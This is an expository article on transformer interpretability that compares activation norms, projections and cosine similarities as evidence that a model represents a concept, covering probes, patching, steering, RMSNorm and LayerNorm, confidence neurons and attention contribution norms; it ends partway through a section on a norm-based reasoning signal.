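# Activation Magnitude Versus Direction as Evidence That a Model Represents a Concept

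## What norm, direction and patching are each supposed to show

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output by examining the numbers it computes in between, called activations. Researchers often claim that a language model *represents* a concept, for example that a film review is favourable, that a noun is plural, or that a statement is true. They support such claims with three kinds of evidence. The first is that an activation, or a group of them, is large when the concept is present. The second is that a direction in the space of activations separates inputs that have the concept from inputs that lack it. The third is that copying part of the internal state from one run of the model into another changes the output as the concept would. The three can disagree, partly because they are evidence for different claims.

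### Hidden states as vectors

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. This list usually has between 768 and 12,288 numbers, according to *Week 2*, a set of Northeastern University course notes on controlling models through their activations. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Because the blocks don't overwrite the stream, a contribution from an early layer can persist to the end of the stack.

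A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point, and school geometry carries over to any number of coordinates. The norm of a hidden state h is its length:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

Dividing h by its norm leaves a vector of length 1, the direction of h. To find how far h reaches along some other direction s, one multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The result is the dot product h·s, and when s has length 1 it is the projection of h on s, negative if h points the other way. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by both norms. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between them. These quantities hang together in one equation:

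projection of h on s = ‖h‖ × cosine similarity of h and s

Suppose a model's hidden states have three coordinates. A favourable film review produces the hidden state a = (100, 1, 0), and an unfavourable one produces b = (100, −1, 0). The second coordinate represents sentiment, the concept of interest. The first is large and identical for both reviews, and the third is zero for both.

| Quantity | a | b |
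|---|---|---|
| Norm of the whole vector | 100.005 | 100.005 |
| First coordinate | 100 | 100 |
| Projection on (0, 1, 0), the sentiment direction | 1 | −1 |
| Projection on (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the first two axes | 71.4 | 70.0 |

States a and b have norms that are equal to the last digit, the same largest coordinate, and a cosine similarity of almost 1. However, their projections on the sentiment direction separate the reviews perfectly, with a threshold at zero.

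### Three quantities called magnitude

When researchers write that an activation has a large magnitude, they may mean the norm of the whole hidden state, the size of a single coordinate, or the size of the projection on a concept direction. In the toy case, the norm is 100.005, the coordinates have sizes 100 and 1, and the projection has size 1. The projection is among the smallest numbers in the table, but it is the only one of the three measures that relates to sentiment by construction.

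A projection depends on a choice of direction, and so does the size of one coordinate, which is the projection onto one of the axes. A researcher who reports that "the truth activation is large" has first chosen a direction and then measured a length along it, so the contrast between magnitude and direction is often false. The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the choice of direction. A direction that leans towards the first axis gives large projections for both reviews, and almost all of their size comes from the coordinate that has nothing to do with sentiment.

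The norm of the whole vector can be separated from everything else about it. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, split a hidden state into its norm and its unit vector, and call the projection of the unit vector on a concept direction the angular concept score. This score is the cosine similarity between the state and the concept direction, and it can rank states differently from the ordinary projection. State a has a projection of 1 on the sentiment direction and an angular score of about 0.01. A state (10, 1, 0) would have the same projection but an angular score of about 0.1. Whether sentiment is equally strong in the two states or ten times stronger in the second depends on which measure matters to later layers. This question arises in transformers because a normalization layer typically rescales the hidden state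 to a standard size before a block processes it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason for looking at projections at all is the linear representation hypothesis: concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and the intensity of a concept on a given input corresponds to the projection on its direction. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, connected the idea to two practices, measuring concepts with linear classifiers and controlling them by intervention. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an informal picture, in which an input about the Matterhorn lands far along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak" all at once. A formula in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) makes the same idea exact. With the letters changed to fit the example above, it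 reads:

h = h₀ + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here h₀ is a vector that is the same for every input, the v's are nearly perpendicular directions of length 1, and each α is the strength of one direction on the current input. The toy states fit the formula with h₀ = (100, 0, 0), the single direction (0, 1, 0), and a strength of 1 or −1.

The formula does not assign a meaning to the norm of the whole vector. If the directions are exactly perpendicular and the constant is zero, then ‖h‖² = α₁² + α₂² + … + αₖ², so the norm combines the strengths of all concepts and cannot identify any one of them. If the constant is large, as in the toy case, the norm mostly measures the constant. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, observe that the hypothesis as usually formulated does not address magnitude, although norms vary across tokens and layers.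 In the layers where they intervened on Pythia-410M, a small open model, norms typically ranged from 15 to 25. The hypothesis leaves open whether this variation has any function. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, go further and define a two-sided concept such as "untruthful to truthful" as a unit vector, which excludes length from the concept.

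The word "linear" has also had several meanings. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: a simple classifier can read the concept, moving hidden states along a direction changes the output, and the hidden state is a sum of such directions. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that an influential earlier definition from the company had conflated two claims, that each concept is one-dimensional and that concepts behave linearly. Olah kept only the second, which means that the network combines concepts by adding their vectors and expresses a stronger concept with a longer vector in the same direction. A single concept may still occupy several dimensions. The standard example is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Moving around the circle changes the day, and moving outward would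 change the intensity.

How far the linear representation hypothesis is true depends on how broadly it is stated. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the term by the end of 2025. They regard the strong form, that every concept a network uses is a linear direction, as contradicted by cases such as the days of the week, which are represented in a circle. They regard the weak form, that some concepts are linear directions, as nearly impossible to refute. They recommend limiting each claim to one model, one location inside it, one concept and one set of inputs. The concept has to be exact because the same activations can count as evidence for or against a linear representation, depending on the label. In an experiment on a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers predicted from the hidden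 states whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

### The tools

Five methods supply most of the evidence.

- A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a concept from hidden states and then tests on inputs left out of the training.
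- Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value, either zero or its average over many inputs, so that the researcher can see what the output loses.
- Activation patching replaces all or part of a hidden state with the value it takes on another input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat it as an "interchange intervention", in which every inserted value is one that the network reaches on some actual input.
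- Steering changes hidden states along a concept direction while the model runs, most simply by adding a multiple of that direction.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large learned stock. In Northeastern's example it turns 768 numbers into 16,384, most of them zero on any one input. Each learned direction, with its activation, is a latent.

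The result of an ablation can depend on whether a coordinate is set to zero or to its average. In the toy case, setting the first coordinate to zero changes it from 100 to 0 in both states, a value the model never otherwise produces there. The output may then collapse, which could be mistaken for evidence that the coordinate encodes sentiment. Setting it to its average, 100, changes nothing. The second coordinate averages zero over the two reviews, so both ablations set it to zero and erase the difference between the reviews.

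Steering is also hard to interpret because adding a vector generally changes the hidden state's norm as well as its angle. Adding 2 units of the sentiment direction to b produces exactly a, with the norm unchanged. Adding 100 units produces (100, 99, 0), which raises the norm to 141 and the angular score to about 0.7. An effect on the output could then come from the change in norm or the change in angle.

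### Present, readable, used

The statement that a hidden state represents a concept can mean any of three things, each stronger than the last. The first is that the state carries information about the concept, so that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about whether the input has the concept. The second is that this information can be read linearly, by a projection and a threshold. For example, a pair of coordinates might be (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the concept is present and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. The product of the coordinates always shows whether the concept is present, but no straight line separates the two groups. A linear probe would fail on these states even though they contain the information.

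Even if a network stores concepts as sums of vectors, being able to read them linearly is an additional requirement. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares how many dimensions a network needs with and without that requirement. If it stores m concepts and at most k are active at once, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough when any reading method is allowed. When the concepts must be read by projection, the number needed grows almost with the square of k. The paper also distinguishes the vector along which a network stores a concept from the vector a probe uses to read it. Suppose the paper's example concepts, "cat" and "happy", are stored along (1, 0) and (1, 1). A text with one unit of each has the state (2, 1). Its projection on the cat vector is 2, which is too high because the happy vector also has a component in that direction.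 The dot product with (1, −1) is 1, which is correct. A concept can therefore have different storage and reading directions, and what a paper reports as "the" direction may be either.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that later layers compute with it and the output depends on it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and they note that a probe gives evidence only about formation. A probe is separate from the model, so it can succeed on information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

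In machine learning, "representation" often means any hidden state. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that a term this broad no longer picks out anything useful. Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what else the word should require. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria and an experimental test for each. Harding places the hidden state between an upstream system, the layers that produce it, and a downstream system, the layers that take it as input.

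The information criterion requires that the activations carry information about the concept. A probe that succeeds on new inputs can establish this. The use criterion requires that the model use that information to perform its task. To test this, a researcher removes only that information from the hidden state and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, suppose the concept is grammatical number and the text is "the man with the children". If the model originally gave "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent, removing the information should move the two towards an even split. A switch to "was" would also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence about number.

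Harding's third criterion, the most contested of the three, is that the hidden state must be able to misrepresent. A model might wrongly judge "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because its hidden state marks "waltzes" as a verb. The test is to correct only that mark and see whether the judgment improves. With this criterion, a representation can explain a model's errors as well as its successes. Yetman requires information that the system can exploit, that enables robust behaviour and that plays a causal part in it, but has no separate condition for error. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to say when an error has occurred, because a network never departs from an exact description of what it computes. The network can misrepresent only if there is reason to prefer a simpler description that it sometimes violates.

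All three criteria apply to the film reviews. A probe reads the second coordinate without error, which shows that the information is present and linearly readable. Two models could have these same hidden states but use them differently. In the first, the later layers give the verdict "favourable" whenever the second coordinate is positive. In the second, the later layers do not use that coordinate and instead take the verdict from the hidden state of an earlier token, "wonderful". Both models classify both reviews correctly, and the probe scores 100 per cent on both models, so neither the outputs nor the probe can distinguish them. Copying the second coordinate of b into a does distinguish them, because the verdict flips in the first model and stays the same in the second.

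An ironic review that pans a film in words of praise might produce the state (100, 1, 0) in the first model and get the verdict "favourable". If setting the second coordinate to −1 corrects the verdict, one reading is that the state misrepresented the review's sentiment. Another is that the coordinate represented words of praise all along and was correct. The probe's perfect score on the two original reviews and the flip under patching fit either reading, because the wording of those reviews matched their sentiment.

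## How normalization layers and rescaling affect norms and angles

Whether a block responds to a hidden state's projection on a concept direction or to its angular score depends on the normalization layer in front of the block. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a simpler and faster alternative to LayerNorm. For a hidden state h with n coordinates, the formulas are:

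RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ × hᵢ / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + hₙ²) / n)

LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ × (hᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ, where μ is the mean of the coordinates and σ their standard deviation

The gain gᵢ and the offset bᵢ are learned and are the same for every input. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm turns (100, 1, 0) into (1.73, 0.017, 0) and (10, 1, 0) into (1.72, 0.17, 0). The sentiment coordinate was 1 in both states before RMSNorm, but afterward it is about ten times larger in the second state than in the first, so a block that receives RMSNorm's output responds to the angular score.

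Doubling the hidden state changes nothing for that block. Since RMS(2h) = 2 × RMS(h), the factor of 2 cancels, and both (3, 4) and (6, 8) become (0.85, 1.13). It cancels in LayerNorm too, because the mean and the standard deviation also double. (Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the match is very close but not perfect.)

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean across coordinates, which removes any constant added to all of them. The states (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of −1. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 9, 10) and (9, 11, 10), whose cosine similarity is 0.987, but a block behind LayerNorm receives the same two inputs as before. In a LayerNorm model, the cosine similarity between raw hidden states can therefore come almost entirely from a component that no block receives.

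### Why a longer state turns less

The norm still matters, because normalization applies only to the copy of the hidden state that enters a block. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one layer of the usual design as two steps:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

Each block's output joins the unnormalized state. Suppose a block adds (0, 1). It turns the state (3, 4) into (3, 5), a rotation of about 5.9 degrees. It turns (6, 8) into (6, 9), a rotation of only about 3.2 degrees. In general, if an update has a component p along the state and a component q perpendicular to it, the angle of rotation θ is given by

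tan θ = q / (‖h‖ + p)

In the example, p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, so the tangent is 0.6/5.8 for the shorter state and 0.6/10.8 for the longer one. The two states started with the same direction but now have different directions, so the next block receives different inputs. Doubling a hidden state therefore affects every block after it except the first.

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a block cannot adapt its output to each token's norm, since normalization has removed that information from its input. At best its output suits the average norm, so it rotates unusually long hidden states too little and short ones too much. The paper introduces an alternative in which each layer rotates the state by an amount that doesn't depend on the norm, and a separate number tracks the norm. This design reached a lower training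 loss than ordinary transformers, with the largest gains in the deepest models. This suggests that the rotation's dependence on the norm is mostly a side effect of the usual design, at least in the middle layers.

### Growth with depth

Adding an update u to a state h changes the squared norm as follows:

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2(h·u) + ‖u‖²

The last term is never negative, so the norm grows unless the update points far enough against the state. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) work out the simplest case in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*. If every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared norm after L layers is L, and the norm is about √L. A hundred such updates give a norm of about 10, compared with 100 if they all pointed the same way. Figliolia and Millidge expect updates to be close to aligned early in training,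 when block outputs point roughly in the direction of the original token embedding. Later layers could compensate by producing longer outputs, but Csordás and colleagues note that this takes larger weights, which most training penalizes through weight decay.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, found that the norm of the residual stream grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers they analysed. They also report per-layer growth factors of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326, respectively. These can't hold throughout a model, because 1.326 compounded over the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base would multiply the norm by more than 25,000.

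*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper rise in LLaMA-3.2-1B, from a mean norm of 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. This figure needs caution because that model appears to have only 16 layers, so the second number may belong to a different model. The paper's argument for exponential growth also has a gap, because it assumes that each update u points along the state h but drops the term 2(h·u), which is zero only when the two are perpendicular. If the state has norm 5 and the update has norm 1, their sum has norm 6 when they are aligned and about 5.1 when they are perpendicular.

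Growth of even a few times is enough to spoil comparisons between layers. Take an early layer where the norm is 20 and a later one where it is 86, which is 4.3 times as much:

| Measurement | Norm 20 | Norm 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity for a projection of 10 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Size of an update of norm 4, relative to the state | 20% | 4.7% |
| Rotation from a perpendicular steering vector of norm 5 | 14° | 3.3° |

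If a researcher steers with the same coefficient at both layers and finds a weaker effect at the later one, they can't conclude that the later layer uses the concept less. The steering vector would need a norm of 21.5 to turn the longer state by 14 degrees. Dividing coefficients by the typical norm at each layer removes this difference, as long as the researcher excludes the first token when calculating that norm, because massive activations can make its state many times longer than the rest. The two experiments still differ because a change at an early layer passes through more blocks.

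Relative size is also a limited measure of importance, because a layer's output can be small compared with the residual stream and still matter a great deal for predicting the next word. Csordás and colleagues divided the norm of each layer's output by the norm of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. The ratio was steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the computations of later layers little, but it harmed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

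### Norm and confidence

Models use the norm for a specific purpose in at least one place. After the last block, a final normalization layer rescales the hidden state, and the unembedding matrix turns it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last feed-forward block. Each neuron is one coordinate of the block's internal vector, and it adds a multiple of its own output vector to the residual stream. Earlier researchers had noticed that a few of these neurons had unusually long output vectors but almost no direct effect on any particular token's logit. This was odd because weight decay should have shrunk weights that did nothing.

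These neurons affect the logits through the final normalization. The unembedding of GPT-2 Small takes a 768-dimensional input, but about a dozen directions in that space have almost no influence on the logits. The neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely in the span of those directions. When such a neuron is active, it lengthens the hidden state, so the normalization layer divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together.

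For example, suppose a final hidden state is (3, 4, 0) and the logits of two tokens are 5 times its first and second coordinates after RMSNorm. The third coordinate has no direct effect on either logit. The logits are 5.2 and 6.9, which gives the second token a probability of 85 per cent. A neuron then adds 12 to the third coordinate, which raises the norm from 5 to 13. The larger norm reduces the logits to 2.0 and 2.7, and the second token's probability falls to 66 per cent.

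Stolfo and colleagues tested this by ablation. They set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in the model's prediction loss over 25,600 tokens, then repeated the ablation with the denominator of the final LayerNorm held at its original value. Fixing the denominator made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six suspected confidence neurons, it changed the ablation's effect a lot, and in some cases removed most of it. The researchers found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In text that repeats itself, the neurons lowered the model's confidence that the repetition would continue, which limits the loss when the repetition stops.

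Researchers often use a shortcut called direct logit attribution, in which they treat the final normalization as a fixed scaling and project a component's output straight onto the logits. This method misleadingly shows almost no effect from these neurons. Their large weights were a better clue that they mattered, but did not alone reveal what they were for.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues later checked the mechanism by removing the normalization. In GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced σ with a constant in one normalization layer at a time and briefly retrained the model after each step. On text whose tokens had all appeared in the retraining data, the loss was only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best model that kept its normalization. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest confidence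 neurons raised the loss, but it had no effect in the version without normalization. That version was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The researchers suspect that disabling the confidence neurons explains only part of this overconfidence.

For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution's estimates missed the true direct effects by 49 per cent of their average size. In the models without normalization, the error was zero. Removing normalization did not improve a similar shortcut for activation patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients instead of running it, so that shortcut's errors must come mainly from other parts of the network.

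Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. That is fair for models retrained to work without it, but the original models depend on it. Removing all the LayerNorm layers at once broke them beyond repair, and the retraining included a penalty that pushed the norms of different tokens closer together. The largest model without normalization also failed badly on very few texts from a broader collection. These failures raised its average loss on that collection from 2.4 to 130, while the median barely changed.

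### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

Norms and angles also depend on choices that don't affect the network's output. Suppose one matrix W₁ produces a vector and the next matrix W₂ takes it as input. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged, so the network gives the same output for every input. But every vector z between the two matrices becomes Az. If A multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine similarity falls from 0.71 to 0.10. If A divides the second coordinate by 10 instead, the similarity rises to 0.995.

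The activations of single neurons can be rescaled in the same way. In the feed-forward blocks of many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which is a linear function of the block's input. Multiplying the weights of that linear function by 10 makes the neuron's activation 10 times larger on every input, and dividing the neuron's output weights by 10 then restores the block's original output. An activation of 50 is therefore no stronger evidence than an activation of 5 unless one also considers the output weights.

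In the residual stream, RMSNorm rules out most of these changes. Stretching one coordinate alters the RMS by a factor that differs from state to state, and no fixed change to the next matrix can undo that for all inputs. A rotation leaves every norm as it was, so the RMS stays the same. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate the whole residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer without changing its output. With the state as a row vector and Q as any rotation matrix, the key step is:

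RMSNorm(hQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(h)

If RMSNorm's gains are first multiplied into the next matrix, rotating the residual stream doesn't change the model's output, as long as the embedding, every matrix that feeds into or out of a block, and the unembedding absorb the rotation or its inverse. Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They rotated the stream so that its main directions of variation lined up with the axes, then deleted the axes with the least variation. This removed up to 25 per cent of Llama-2 70B's parameters while preserving 99 per cent of its performance on test tasks.

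LayerNorm does not commute with every rotation, because subtracting the mean removes the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *SliceGPT* moves the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

Because RMSNorm cancels constant factors, like the factor of 2 above, multiplying the embedding and all block outputs by the same constant scales every hidden state by that constant without changing the model's output. A norm of 20 in one model and 200 in another may therefore reflect only an arbitrary choice of scale.

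| Change to the weights | Norms | Cosine similarities | Single coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the residual stream | Same | Same | Change |
| Multiplying the whole stream by a constant | All change by one factor | Same | All change by one factor |
| Stretching some coordinates, where no normalization follows | Change | Change | Change |

A rotation can turn (3, 4) into (5, 0), so the size of a single coordinate in the residual stream is, by itself, weak evidence about the function the network computes. Cosine similarities between hidden states are more reliable, at least under RMSNorm. Some facts remain true under all three changes. If a linear probe separates two groups of states before the change, some linear probe separates them afterwards. Patching an entire hidden state also has the same effect as before, whereas patching a single coordinate may not. *The Linear Representation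 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a related theoretical point by describing the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### Cosine similarity in learned embeddings

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that rescaling coordinates can change cosine similarities without changing a model's predictions. They studied recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. One common way of training such a model penalizes only the size of the predictions. Multiplying any coordinate of the user vectors by a constant and dividing the same coordinate of the item vectors by it then gives an equally good solution with different cosine similarities. In one extreme case,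 where the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, a permitted rescaling makes all the item vectors perpendicular, so that by cosine similarity each item resembles only itself.

In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, rescaling one trained model in different ways greatly changed which items appeared similar. A second training method, which penalizes the user and item vectors separately, has a unique solution and so gives unique cosine similarities. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those similarities match human judgments. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks.

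A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), accepts the result but attributes it to training on dot products and then measuring angles. If training keeps every vector at length 1, the coordinates can no longer be stretched freely and cosine similarity is well defined. Language models fall between these cases because RMSNorm prevents stretching in the residual stream, as the rotation result shows, but the unembedding vectors usually have no fixed length.

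Park and colleagues faced the problem in the unembedding space, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out in symbols. Let λ be the final vector for a text, after normalization, and γ(y) the unembedding vector of token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). For any invertible matrix A, replacing each γ(y) with Aγ(y), and λ with the inverse transpose of A times λ, leaves every dot product unchanged, and therefore every probability. The replacement can still change the ordinary angle between two concept directions in this space, so that angle is partly an accident of training.

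In Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, the answer is a different dot product, the causal inner product. It should make two concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the practical recipe: compute the covariance matrix Σ of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary, transform each vector by Σ^(−1/2), and take the ordinary dot product. For two concept vectors u and v this comes to

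⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

If A transforms the unembedding vectors, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the A's cancel, so the result is the same for every choice of A.

The effect appears in a vocabulary of four words with the unembedding vectors (0, 0) for "king", (1, 1) for "queen", (2, 0) for "roi" and (3, 1) for "reine". The step from English to French is (2, 0) and the step from male to female is (1, 1). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.71, as if French words were more feminine. The covariance matrix has the rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). The causal inner product of the two steps, computed with this matrix, is zero because each combination of language and sex occurs once. It would not be zero if most of the French words referred to women.

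The cancellation of A follows from algebra, but the meaning of a right angle in this geometry is open to dispute. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, reports that the perpendicular directions appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. One likely reason is that most unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are already close to perpendicular, and dividing out the covariance removes much of what they share. If so, a causal inner product near zero is weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts separate, while a value far from zero is more informative because it would rarely arise by chance.

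## Claims that rest on the size of activations

Norms depend on depth and on arbitrary choices of scale, but size can still be good evidence when the model's computation uses it directly, as with confidence neurons. Researchers have also used size to measure how much attention collects from each token, to detect when a model is reasoning, and to explain how a small network stores a sequence. These claims concern different quantities, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

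### What attention collects from each token

An attention block consists of several heads. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token it can read from, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers often took a large weight as evidence that the head drew a lot of information from that token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that the weight is only one of two factors. The head also transforms each token's vector x into another vector f(x), and its output is a weighted sum of the results:

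yᵢ = αᵢ₁f(x₁) + αᵢ₂f(x₂) + … + αᵢₙf(xₙ), where f(x) = (xV + b)O

Here yᵢ is the output for token i, αᵢⱼ is the weight on token j, V and O are learned matrices, and b is a learned offset. Token j contributes the vector αᵢⱼf(xⱼ), whose norm is the weight times the norm of f(xⱼ).

Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.9 to a separator between passages and 0.1 to the word "wonderful". If f maps the separator to (0.1, 0) and "wonderful" to (0, 4), their contributions are (0.09, 0) and (0, 0.4). The contribution from "wonderful" is more than four times as large, even though its weight is a ninth of the separator's.

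The norm of f(x) also avoids one of the ambiguities of rescaling. Changing coordinates between V and O without changing the head's output alters the vector passed between them, but f(x) stays the same.

The distinction changed how researchers understood BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT's input has a separator token after each passage. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that heads gave this token very large weights, yet changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. But it was unclear how a head could give a token most of the weight and collect almost nothing from it.

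Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 sequences from Wikipedia and recorded both factors in all 144 heads. The separator again had large weights, but its contributions were small because f(x) was short. The rank correlation between weight and the norm of f(x), which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.69 for the separator. It was −0.34 for the special token that opens each sequence, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The two factors largely cancelled for the separator, so BERT's heavy attention to it was a way of collecting little. (Why such tokens attract attention in the first place is a matter for the section on attention sinks.)

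For ordinary words, the correction is usually smaller. Within a head, the norm of f(x) typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average, so the weight is often a fair guide to the contribution. The norm was strongly correlated with a word's rarity (rank correlation 0.75). The correlation between weight and rarity was 0.06, although it rose to 0.28 without punctuation and special tokens.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure against word alignments made by people. They trained a German-to-English translation model and matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest contribution. The table gives the error rates of these matches (lower is better).

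| English word to match | Largest weight, best layer | Largest contribution, best layer | Largest contribution, layer with the largest contributions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word the model has just received | 29.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| The word the model is about to produce | 47.7 | 41.4 | 83.0 |

Contributions gave better alignments than weights in both settings. But when the task was to match the word about to be produced, the layer with the largest contributions had an error rate of 83.0, worse than the average layer's 62.9. That layer was moving a lot of information that was wrong for this task.

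The norm of a contribution also doesn't show how contributions combine. Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 0.2). The first two cancel, so the output is (0, 0.2), which comes entirely from the token with the smallest contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues account for cancellation between heads by summing a token's contributions across heads before taking the norm, but contributions from different tokens can still cancel.

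A component shared by every f(x) causes a similar problem. If f(x₁) = (10, 1) and f(x₂) = (10, −1), the first coordinate of the output is 10 however the head divides its attention, because the weights add up to 1. Only the second coordinate depends on the weights, but the first accounts for nearly all of both norms. The offset b creates such a shared component, the vector bO. Kobayashi and colleagues left a different offset out of their analysis because a fixed vector does not affect the interaction between tokens, and the same reason applies to bO. Subtracting the average of f(x) over the tokens would remove the shared component.

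Even with these corrections, the norm measures how much a head takes from a token, not which concept. To support the claim that a head copies grammatical number from "children", a researcher would need to project the head's contribution onto a direction for number, or patch the contribution and check whether the predicted verb form changes.

### The hidden-state norm as a signal of reasoning

An attention head adds up its contributions, so their norms have a clear meaning. The norm of a whole hidden state is harder to interpret because it combines everything the state contains. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) nevertheless propose using this norm to measure how intensively a language model is reasoning.

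They first trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of several models. For each test question, they generated one response with written-out reasoning and one meant to answer directly. They labelled a latent a reasoning feature if its average activation was much higher in the responses with written-out reasoning. In the Qwen3 models, these latents became far more active in roughly the last quarter of the layers, where the norm of the hidden state also rose sharply.

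The mathematical argument starts from the fact that, for perpendicular directions, the squared norm is the sum of the squared strengths. The paper's lemma applies this to the latent activations z₁ to zₘ and allows for small departures from the ideal:

| ‖h‖² − (z₁² + … + zₘ²) | ≤ 2ε‖h‖ + 3ε² + δ

Here ε limits the length of whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and δ covers directions that are not exactly perpendicular.

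The theorem then compares the average hidden state t of a reasoning response with the average state d of a direct one. It assumes that d is a base component plus negligible noise, and that t is the same base plus a reasoning component r. It also assumes that r is nearly perpendicular to the base and that the autoencoder assigns the two components to separate latents. Then ‖t‖² − ‖d‖² is close to ‖r‖², and the total increase S in the activation of the reasoning latents satisfies

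c₁√(‖t‖² − ‖d‖² − η) ≤ S ≤ c₂√(‖t‖² − ‖d‖² + η)

where η collects the errors and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

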